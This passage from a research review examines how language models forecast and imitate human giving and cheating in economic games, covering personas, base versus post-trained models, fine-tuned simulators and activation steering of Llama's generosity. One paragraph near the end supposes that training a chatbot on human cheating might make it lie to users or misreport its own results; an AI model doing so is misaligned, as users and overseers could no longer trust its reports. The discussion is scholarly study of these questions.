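A model may also judge people by a standard it doesn't apply to itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested this by repeating a 2019 human experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

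Each model first considered a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then revised the estimate after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. The models started out more confident than people that the man was the pilot, and revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

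After some unrelated questions, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about someone who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The median ratings were 3 or 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness in all 840 runs.

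Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the fact that most pilots are men. But the models had not made the judgment they condemned. When asked the surgery question in a preliminary study, both models always answered that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors.

That answer also follows from the models' other beliefs. In a separate experiment, they almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, whether a man or a woman, and the person who says the man is more likely to be a doctor is wrong. The surgeon's sex matters only if some nurses operate. Suppose 50% of doctors and 1% of nurses have performed surgery. Starting from GPT-4o's typical estimate of 73% that the man is the doctor, Bayes' rule gives a 99% chance that a man who has performed surgery is the doctor, and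 a 95% chance for a woman. People's estimates allowed for some nurses who operate, so the charge of hypocrisy fits people better than it fits the models.

A harsh judgment also didn't always lead to harsh treatment. When the models could share a small imaginary sum with the person, Claude gave nothing to someone who had said the man was more likely and 15 cents to someone who had said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents, although it had given the first person's statement a low rating, so its moral judgments would have been a bad guide to its choices.

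A cleaner test of cheating would use the same scenario throughout. A model would choose what to report after rolling a two, then judge Ana for making the same report.

### Telling a model to be selfish

Researchers call an assigned character a persona. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave 15 short descriptions, in five groups, to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The altruistic personas included a selfless philanthropist, and the selfish ones included a cunning strategist. The control prompts mentioned a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or left the description blank.

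| Persona | Dictator game: average cooperation | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: average cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

In the dictator game, where a higher score means giving more, GPT-3.5 clearly distinguished selfish from altruistic behaviour. The control score may have been low partly because the instructions gave the model the goal of earning money for itself.

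Because the prisoner's dilemma lasted six rounds, even a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate. In each round, each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected, while a lone defector earned $7 and a lone cooperator nothing. Two of the four simulated partners copied the model's previous move. If such a partner starts by cooperating, a player who cooperates for five rounds and then defects earns $32, compared with $22 for defecting throughout. The other two partners always cooperated or always defected, and against them a player earns most by never cooperating.

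A selfish player who knew how each partner behaved would therefore cooperate in 42% of rounds overall, almost exactly the selfish personas' average. This match doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 had identified what was in a selfish player's interest, because in the newest of the three versions that Phelps and Russell tested, the selfish personas' cooperation did not differ significantly between partners.

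#### Caricatures of selfish people

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared selfish and unselfish chatbot personas with real people in the trust game. The chatbots were the late 2023 and early 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. The human data came from 82 women, classified by how much they gave in a dictator game. About 30% gave less than a tenth of the money and counted as selfish, and about 30% gave at least three-tenths and counted as unselfish.

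| One-round trust game | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, selfish | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 49% | about 66% | 18% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | about 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | about 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | about 37% |

All three selfish personas sent some money. Sending money can be selfish if the sender expects to get more back, but each model played both sides of the game and Claude's selfish persona returned nothing, so it lost what it sent as the first player. The amount it sent was also unstable, at 66% in the first round of a six-round game but only 18% when a die roll could end the game early.

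The models mostly exaggerated the difference between selfish and unselfish people. In the human data, the two groups returned almost the same share, while the models' selfish and unselfish personas differed by about 20 to 43 points. Part of this is due to the design, because the women were labelled selfish only because they had given little in another game, whereas the models were told to be selfish, which calls for a stronger contrast.

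Training text may also encourage caricatures. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* cites research in which models assigned a demographic identity answered more like outsiders describing a group than like its members. A likely reason is that writers tend to mention identity when describing other people. The same could be true of selfishness, since few people describe themselves as selfish.

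#### Personas and answer formats

The same paper tested 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. It compared the choices four models made with and without each persona in five roles in economic games. The choices differed significantly in 35.7% of the 280 comparisons. Occupations changed the choices more often (48.3%) than the other characteristics did (26.3%).

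Changing the answer format had at least as much effect. When the models had to pick from 21 options instead of freely writing a number, their choices changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%). If a study changes both the persona and the answer format, we can't tell which of them changed the model's choices.

These percentages show how often the results changed, not by how much. Without a persona, GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in every dictator game, so even a small shift from that amount could be statistically significant. In another part of the paper, the models made 25 choices about dividing a budget, and the researchers measured how consistent those choices were with a single set of preferences. No persona changed that consistency significantly, so personas seem to affect a model's apparent preferences more than how consistently its choices follow them.

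### What a useful profile contains

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, built 1,000 personas from the measured traits of 1,000 real Americans, whereas Ma's random profiles described people who didn't exist. The traits included altruism, trust, patience, attitudes to risk and willingness to punish others. The models then played the ultimatum game using these personas, and the researchers compared the results with those of a different group of people.

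The personas helped most with decisions to accept or reject an offer. Without them, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100. The better of two sets of traits reduced the distance from the human results by 58% to 69%, depending on the model. For the offers themselves, the distance fell by only 14% to 33%. This makes sense, because a person's willingness to punish others strongly predicts whether she will reject an unfair offer, while choosing an offer also requires a guess about what the other player will accept.

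*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) tested which information about people helps when the rules of a game change. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They listed features of behaviour that earlier research suggested might matter, such as a tendency to make promises.
2. A model read records of real participants' moves, along with any messages and survey answers, and scored each person on these features from 0 to 10, citing the evidence for each score.
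3. Another model played the games with different parts of these profiles, and the researchers kept the features that brought its results closest to the human ones.
4. They tested the chosen features on new participants playing under new rules.

A score of 100 means the simulation matched the human outcomes about as well as another sample of people would. A score of 0 is that of a simple baseline with no information about people, such as choosing at random.

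| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | Best single feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-player bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Variants of the 11–20 game | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The general-purpose personas, taken from existing collections of demographic backstories and survey summaries, helped much less than one well-chosen feature of behaviour for each game. In the public goods game, that feature was how sharply a person cuts her contributions after others behave badly, for example by contributing nothing. In bargaining, it was a tendency to propose large package deals, and in the 11–20 game, sensitivity to the payoffs.

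Adding all the other features did not clearly help, and in bargaining it made the simulation significantly worse. Some plausible features made predictions worse even on their own. For example, telling the model how readily people made promises about their contributions made its predictions for the public goods game less accurate than giving it no profile.

A profile can also fail when it comes from the wrong kind of game. The best feature from the 11–20 game reduced the score in the public goods game from −1.0 to −68.0. Knowing how strongly someone responds to payoffs when choosing a single number evidently gave the model little usable information about how that person treats a group over many rounds. The best features also changed when the researchers used other models, so a feature that helps one model isn't necessarily a basic trait of human character.

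A profile for predicting cheating would therefore probably need to include evidence of how a person behaved when she could gain by lying and nobody could check. Her age and occupation would probably add little. Even relevant evidence may improve only some predictions. In the 11–20 game, profiles improved the model's predictions of the overall mix of requests across games with similar rules, but the model did better without them when the researchers scored requests separately for each set of payoffs. Similarly, a profile could let a model predict the overall amount of cheating correctly but not what happens when the reward for lying doubles.

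### Playing a selfish person without knowing how many there are

It is tempting to infer that a model that can play a selfish person must know how selfish people are. But predicting a group requires two kinds of information: how each type of person behaves, and how common each type is. With two types, average giving is

H = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *a*,

where *w* is the share of selfish people, *s* is how much they give and *a* is how much the others give. A model that follows an instruction to be selfish supplies, at best, the value of *s*. Nothing in its play reveals *w*.

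Suppose a model gives 5% when playing a selfish person and 45% when playing an altruistic one, which is close to GPT-3.5's scores. If 20% of the personas are selfish, average giving is 37%. If 60% are, it is 21%. A researcher can reproduce the human average of 28.3% by making 42% of the personas selfish, but she could match any average between 5% and 45% by changing that share. The match would therefore result from the share she chose, not from the model's knowledge of people, and would be little evidence that the model plays either type realistically.

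In the successful simulations, this information came from human data. Kitadai and colleagues gave each persona the traits of one real person, so the mix of types matched their survey sample. The behavioural profiles also came from real participants, in proportions that reflected the earlier experiments. The model did not have to estimate how many people were selfish in either case.

Evidence on GPT-4 suggests that a model can imitate a type of person without accurately predicting how common that type is. When assigned the role of a selfish player in the trust game, ChatGPT-4 returned only 7%. But GPT-4's forecasts for dictator games clearly underestimated how many people give nothing. Conversely, the general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* described the distribution of human choices much better than they reproduced it by playing.

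Following the instruction shows that a model connects "selfish" with keeping more money. Simulating individual people requires at least that connection, but forecasting may not. A model could have learned from published results that about a third of dictators give nothing, even if it couldn't play such a person convincingly.

A better test would ask the model to forecast both what share of participants give less than a tenth of the money in a dictator game and how much those people send in a trust game. In Ou and colleagues' human data, the answers are about 30% and 49%. Claude's selfish persona sent 20%, but Claude might still have given the right answer if someone had asked it about real people.

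## Do models predict conduct better before they are trained as assistants?

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, predict people better than the assistants made from them when people play several rounds against the same opponent, but generally worse when people make a single decision, as in most dictator games and die-roll tasks. Post-training may distort an assistant's predictions, because raters could reward a flattering picture of how people behave, and this would give the base model an advantage.

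Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. All are open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, because the base versions of models like GPT and Claude are not available to outsiders. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game:

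- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and the participant accepts or rejects the other player's offers.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product that may be good or bad, and the participant decides whether to buy. This happens 20 times.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals. The participant can accept, reject or trade with someone else.
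- In the matrix games, the participant plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, or of a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The opponents were language models. The experimenters either didn't mention this or told participants only that it was possible.

### Reading a prediction from answer probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules, the participant's role and the record of the game so far, followed by the beginning of an answer. Instead of having the model write the rest, they looked up the probabilities of the words for each possible decision. In bargaining, the predicted chance that the participant accepts is

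P(accept) = *p*("accept") / [*p*("accept") + *p*("reject")].

Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 54%, "reject" 36% and all other words 10%. The prediction is 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%.

The formula would also give 60% if the model put 3% on "accept", 2% on "reject" and 95% on something else, but that prediction would mean little. The researchers therefore left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the decision words. They scored each remaining model by the correlation between its predicted chances and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and dropped pairs in which both models scored below 0.3.

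This method suits base models, which often don't follow instructions, and it gives a graded prediction without repeated runs. But it doesn't let the model reason before answering. It also makes F and C harder to tell apart, because a post-trained model given the participant's role may report the probability that it would accept the offer itself.

### Repeated games and single decisions

| Task | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by post-trained models |
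|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models predicted people's decisions better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. Some of the differences were large. In bargaining, the predictions of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions before post-training and −0.36 after it. The post-trained model tended to give offers that people rejected a higher chance of acceptance than offers they accepted. Random errors would have produced a correlation near zero, so post-training must have changed the predictions systematically.

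Still, the base models were only moderately accurate. None reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. The ratio of 9.7 to 1 also depends on which pairs the researchers kept. With no exclusions, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. And the comparisons aren't independent, since 32 of the 120 pairs are versions of Qwen and every model predicted the same human decisions. More reassuringly, the advantage was consistent across all 23 model families and grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

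#### Checking the prompts

The base models received plain text, while the post-trained models received the same material in the chat format they had been trained on. This difference in format explains at most part of the result. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained to use.

A check that matters more for comparing F with C changed the instructions to ask the model to predict what a participant had decided. This should have helped the post-trained models if they had done badly because they were answering for themselves, but it didn't. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with this prompt and 101 to 5 with the standard one. The results could also be this similar because changing one instruction had little effect on a model that had to answer with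 a single word.

Shapira and colleagues tried 14 wordings. Four of them, mostly ones that removed the structured answer format, left too few usable pairs because the base models no longer put enough probability on the decision words. Base models won at least 92% of comparisons under each of the other ten. So the advantage persists when the prompt describes the participant differently, but a researcher using a base model has to set up the answer format carefully.

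#### Where post-trained models did better

The one-shot matrix games came from a collection of 2,416 games with about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models won 4.1 to 1 overall and had a majority of wins in all 12 types of game, including 57 to 14 in the type that contains the prisoner's dilemma. In each of the 1,001 lottery problems, about 30 people chose between two gambles. Post-trained models won 2.2 to 1 on these problems. In both collections, the models predicted the share of people who chose each option, not individual decisions.

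Post-trained models also won more comparisons in the first round of the repeated games: 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games, respectively. Comparing the first round with later ones is useful evidence because the participants and rules are the same, whereas the one-shot games come from a different experiment.

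### Is normative bias the cause?

Shapira and colleagues explain both halves of the result by a normative bias that they attribute to post-training. The bias improves predictions in one-shot games and lotteries, where people stay fairly close to what they approve of or what theory recommends, but worsens them in repeated games, where people bluff and retaliate.

They also describe a possible mechanism. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for approved answers but penalises it for moving far from where it started. In theory, the best trade-off between the two is

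π\*(*x*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β),

where π<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *x*, π\*(*x*) is the probability after training, *r*(*x*) is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a 40% chance that someone will accept an insulting offer. If "accept" earns one more point of reward than "reject" and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "accept" by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the probability rises from 40% to 83%. A prediction that was roughly right becomes badly wrong. But raters reward an assistant's replies to users, and it is an assumption that those rewards carry over to predictions about strangers in a game.

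The best evidence for this explanation comes from the one-shot games, where people's choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for the base models' predictions and 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions, so post-training moved predictions towards the equilibrium, which people partly follow.

However, a preference for kind answers can't explain a shift towards the equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the equilibrium is to defect and raters presumably prefer cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the base version of Llama 3 8B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while the post-trained version moved towards defecting. The cooperative tendency came from the original training text, and post-training restrained it.

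"Normative bias" is too flexible an explanation because it covers both what people approve of and what game theory recommends. If post-trained models predict too much cooperation, the error can be attributed to approval, and if they predict too much defection, it can be attributed to theory. The explanation can be tested only if it specifies in advance which standard applies to which game.

The results from one of the alternative prompts are also evidence against the idea that post-trained models do worse simply because they overestimate how kindly people will act. The prompt described the participant as someone who maximises personal gain, which should have narrowed the gap if that were the cause. Base models still predicted better in 100 comparisons, and post-trained models in 6.

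#### Another explanation

Post-training might instead make models worse at using a long record of someone's behaviour. A base model is trained only to predict how a document continues, including what a particular person in it will do next, while an assistant is also trained to reply to a conversation. Shapira and colleagues point out that a general loss of ability would make post-trained models worse at everything, which they are not. But losing this one ability would make them worse only when there is a record to use, which is the pattern Shapira and colleagues found.

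Repeated choices between two slot machines could separate the explanations. Raters have no reason to approve of one machine over the other, so a normative bias towards approved choices should have little effect. If base models still predicted people much better after the first few choices, the problem would be how post-trained models use the record of earlier rounds. A second test could keep that record but remove the opponent's bad behaviour, so that participants have nothing to retaliate against.

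### What this means for giving and cheating

Base models' advantage in repeated games doesn't show that they would predict giving or cheating better. The giver in a dictator game makes one decision, and a participant in a typical die-roll task makes one report. Post-trained models might predict both better, as they did in the one-shot games.

That analogy is weak too. In the one-shot matrix games, game theory predicts what people do fairly well. In the dictator game, average giving is between the game-theoretic amount and the amount people approve of. A shift towards either standard could make a forecast better or worse, depending on what the base model predicted.

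The results also don't show whether forecasts are too generous overall, because a constant error doesn't change the correlation. Post-training may therefore have caused GPT-4's optimistic forecasts of giving, even if it usually improves correlations in one-shot games.

No published study seems to have compared a base model's forecasts of giving, cheating or helping with those of its post-trained version and with what people did. The closest evidence points in different directions:

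- *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every family, the post-trained model did as well as the base model or better, although all of them did poorly.
- *SimBench* (2025) covers tasks that include moral dilemmas and economic choices. Post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 did best when people mostly agreed, but their advantage shrank as people's answers became more varied.
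- Shapira and colleagues cite work by Suh and colleagues in which post-trained models were much worse than base models at predicting public opinion.

The *SimBench* result is probably the most relevant. Answers in a dictator game are quite varied, so post-training may help less there than in a task where 95% of people do the same thing.

A direct test would take few resources. A researcher could write the start of a results section, such as "Of the 1,000 participants, the number who gave nothing was", and read the probabilities the model assigns to the numbers that could come next. A base model can complete this sentence without having to follow an instruction, and the researcher can give the post-trained version the same text. Using experiments published after both models' training cut-off would rule out memorised results. The comparison would measure F − H before and after post-training.

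### Training on human choices

Besides using a base model or an assistant, researchers can train a model further on records of what people did, which is called fine-tuning. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). Their dataset, Psych-101, contains over 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded a participant's response, not the instructions. The weights they added amount to 0.15% of the original model's.

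The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how well Centaur predicted their choices. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 56% for the actual choice. Centaur also beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available.

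Centaur also did better than the original Llama on experiments outside its training data, which are harder to predict than new people in a familiar experiment. These included a task with three slot machines, a number that none of the training experiments used, and a test of logical reasoning. Two of the new datasets are closer to moral conduct: the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the repeated games that Shapira and colleagues used for their matrix games. However, the Moral Machine measures judgments about hypothetical accidents, and Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decision-making and doesn't yet cover social psychology and economic games properly. Centaur's results are therefore only indirect evidence about giving and cheating.

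#### Predicting the next choice or a whole series

The most practical criticism is that Centaur predicts people's next choices much better than it produces realistic choices of its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. Suppose someone chooses the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the next 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets only one of its 99 predictions wrong, but if the same rule played the game itself, it would never switch machines, even after the odds swap.

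When Centaur played this task, it responded weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid. The ordinary Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but switched more realistically. On a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues had run similar checks with better results. In a task where people balance exploring two machines against using the better one, Centaur explored and earned about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't change its behaviour when it had more choices left. The findings are compatible, because two players can earn the same average amount in different ways.

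This matters for simulations of cheating. If a participant reports nine die rolls honestly and then starts to lie, a model given the earlier reports at each step could predict nearly every report correctly by predicting that the participant will behave as before. The same model might still never simulate a participant who starts to lie, which is what a researcher studying temptation would want to see.

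#### Does it matter how Centaur works?

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far a model resembles people only in its output. This objection matters less for forecasting. Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it behaves realistically.

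But how a model works affects how far it can be trusted in a new situation. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that fine-tuning may produce a specialised mimic that fails in unfamiliar scenarios, and recommends interpreting good results narrowly. The original Centaur paper makes the much broader claim that the model can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers counterexamples to that claim.

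### Training on survey experiments

Kolluri and colleagues trained the Socrates family of models on SocSci210, their collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Each training example contains a description of a participant, what she read, a question and her answer. They started from post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen, although they call these "base" models, so we can't tell from the gains after this training whether true base models predict better.

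They trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. The measure is the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers, with every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Predictions for unseen experiments | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.205 |
| Spreading answers evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen after training (Socrates) | 0.151 |
| A resample of the human answers | 0.125 |

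Before training, Qwen did no better than a rule that ignores the question. Training reduced its distance from the human data by 26% and closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original model and a resample of that data. These figures are from the preprint. The published abstract by Kolluri and colleagues gives an improvement of 36%, and an advantage over GPT-4o of 15% instead of the preprint's 13%.

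Predictions for individuals got slightly worse, with accuracy falling from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model can match the distribution of answers more closely and still predict individuals less accurately. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 4 on a seven-point scale and 30 answer 6. A model that always predicts 4 is off by 0.6 points on average. A model that predicts 4 for a random 70% of people and 6 for the rest gets the distribution exactly right but is off by 0.84 points on average. Kolluri and colleagues raised individual accuracy to 74.0% with a training method that contrasts different people's answers to the same question, but the predicted distributions were less realistic (0.181).

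#### New treatments in a familiar experiment

Training helped most when it included other treatments from the same experiment. For Llama, the distance fell by 71% on the treatments left out of training. This looks promising for cases like the honesty oaths, where a researcher could train a model on the results for some oaths and use it to predict the rest.

But much of the gain may come from learning how people usually answer a question, not how a new treatment changes their answers. If tax compliance is about 80% under most oaths, a model that has learned this number will be close for most new oaths without knowing which ones work. Kolluri and colleagues themselves suggest that models may understand how a treatment changes answers but misjudge the starting level. If they are right, fine-tuning would be most useful for reducing F − H, where ordinary models are weakest.

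SocSci210 consists of closed questions put to Americans in survey experiments, so it has far more data on attitudes than on conduct. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a broader mixture of economic games, personality surveys and research abstracts. The models' errors in predicting groups fell by 46% to 63%, but their errors in predicting individuals fell by only 4% to 12%. The test used new people, but most of its games had appeared in the training data.

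### Does training on conduct change the model's own choices?

Training on people's choices changes how a model behaves. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports that Centaur's behaviour became more human-like after this training on a set of ten measures from psychology experiments. Of the 20 models in *BehaviorBench*, a version of Socrates came closest to the human distribution of first moves in economic games, with a distance of 16.3. It was just ahead of Centaur, even though it was trained on survey experiments.

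The same version of Socrates gave varied answers that resemble a crowd's, but it was poor at predicting a particular player's next move. Its predictions were off by 39.5 points on average, compared with 17.7 for Claude Opus 5. It also got every question wrong in an economics contest on which the best general-purpose models scored 95.6%, so the training seems to have left it unable to do much besides answer as a participant.

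Asking a good general-purpose model directly how a group will behave still works much better than having a fine-tuned model play the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written forecasts for these games were about a third as far from the human distribution as the best fine-tuned model's play.

It's doubtful that the change in play is a change in C. A typical record in Psych-101 describes a task and continues with "You press" and the key that the participant chose. Training on millions of such sentences teaches the model that "you" refers to a person in an experiment, whereas post-training had taught it that "you" refers to the assistant. A fine-tuned model that keeps all the money in a dictator game may therefore be simulating a selfish participant, and its answer shows little about what an assistant built from it would do with a user's money.

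Nobody seems to have tested whether training a chatbot on human giving or cheating makes it lie to users more often. This matters in practice because an accurate simulator of people should sometimes cheat. If half of the participants in a die-roll task overstate their roll, a perfect simulation would include false reports from half of them. A researcher who asks for a simulation wants those false reports, but it would be a serious fault for the same model to misreport its own results.

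## Is knowledge of human conduct stored apart from a model's own tendencies?

Researchers can make a language model give more or less money in a dictator game by altering its internal activity without changing the prompt. If the model's forecast of how much people give stayed the same after such a change, that would be good evidence that it stores its knowledge of people apart from its own tendencies. No published study seems to have checked whether the forecast changes.

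If a model uses the same stored knowledge to predict people's conduct and to make its own choices, training it to share more could make it overestimate how generous people are, and teaching it how selfish people are could make it more selfish. The model's answers alone can't show whether it does this, because a forecast close to its own choice may be a coincidence or may come from projecting its own tendencies onto people.

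Separation would require two things:

- **Reading:** a researcher can read the forecast from the model's internal activity while the model makes a different choice.
- **Changing:** altering the activity behind the choice leaves the forecast in place, and altering the activity behind the forecast leaves the choice in place.

Changing is the stricter test, since a researcher may be able to read two pieces of information even if one depends on the other.

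### Reading information from a model's activity

Llama-3.1-8B, the small open-weight model used in much of this research, passes text through 32 layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Each layer adds its results to these numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from those numbers. To build one for giving, a researcher could run a thousand variants of the dictator game, record the activations just before each answer, and find the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that best matches the amounts given. If the same weighted sum predicts the amounts given in new variants, the activations contain information about how much is given.

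Experiments with probes have shown that models can represent someone else's view alongside their own information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 work in which two small models read stories about people with false beliefs. In a typical story, someone moves Maxi's chocolate to another cupboard while he is away. The probes could decode both what the character believed and what was true, and altering the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered. However, believing that an object is in a certain place is very different from being willing to share money.

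*Cross-Centaur* (2026) used a probe to read people's appetite for risk in a card task from the activations of a model trained to predict human decisions. The model had been given only those people's behaviour in other tasks. But the study doesn't compare the model's information about people with the model's own choices.

Probes can also mislead. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but only because the questions had different formats. A question about 1,000 people and a question about "you" differ in wording too, so a probe could tell them apart even if the model used the same information to answer both.

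A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that drives behaviour. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answers change.

### Changing how much Llama gives

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to do this for giving. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B that it was a decision maker paired with another player and asked how much of $100 it would give away. They averaged the valid amounts among its ten most likely next words, weighted by probability, and got 46.4% of the $100.

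Llama gave 49.1% when prompted as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when prompted as a "selfish" one. The prompts differed only in that word, so any difference in the activations must have come from it.

To find which part of the activity mattered, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is usually easier to interpret than a single activation, which may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers then took four steps:

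1. At each layer, they subtracted the activations under the "selfish" prompt from those under the "generous" one, and measured how much of the difference lay in each feature's direction.
2. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, such as a sum of $20 or the adjectives "prosocial" and "egoistic", and kept features that pointed the same way every time.
3. They selected the 2,048 features with the largest average contribution, which was 0.024% of the total.
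4. They checked which of these were more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and which on more direct judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. They labelled 328 features "System 2" and 327 "System 1", and left the rest unclassified.

Next, they used activation patching to test whether the features affect the choice. They gave Llama the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of some features with those recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Replacing the System 2 features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the System 1 features and 0.6 for a random set of unclassified ones. Giving differed by 27 points between the two prompts, so replacing the System 2 features closed nearly two-fifths of that gap. The reverse replacement raised giving under the "selfish" prompt.

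The labels record only the kinds of questions on which a feature is active, so they don't show that Llama deliberates before it gives. The researchers also found that about two-thirds of the features they linked to strategy make words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, while the others make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely.

#### Steering other games

Patching requires a second prompt to copy values from. Steering avoids this by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations:

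**h**′ = **h** + α**f**,

where **h** is the activations at a layer, **f** combines the differences between "generous" and "selfish" for the System 1 and System 2 features, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. With no persona in the prompt, a positive α moved Llama towards an even split and a negative one moved it towards giving nothing.

The same vector also worked in other games. In the trust game, Llama normally sent 16.4% of its money to the other player. It sent 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

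As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three puzzles with numerical answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and Llama has to give the price of the ball. Its answers to the puzzles hardly changed, so the vector doesn't make every number Llama gives larger or smaller.

This control can't rule out that the vector represents equal shares, or even the number 50, more than generosity. Puzzles like these have a single correct answer, and if Llama is confident of its answer, steering strong enough to change an open-ended choice may not change it. Some of the features directly favour "0" or "50", the same amounts that steering moves Llama's gifts towards. In the ultimatum game, positive steering also raised the smallest offer that Llama would accept, whereas a more generous responder would presumably accept less.

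Asking Llama how much it would *keep* could help distinguish these explanations. It should answer 100 if negative steering makes it more selfish, and zero if the steering pushes it towards the number zero.

### Changing the effect of a persona's gender

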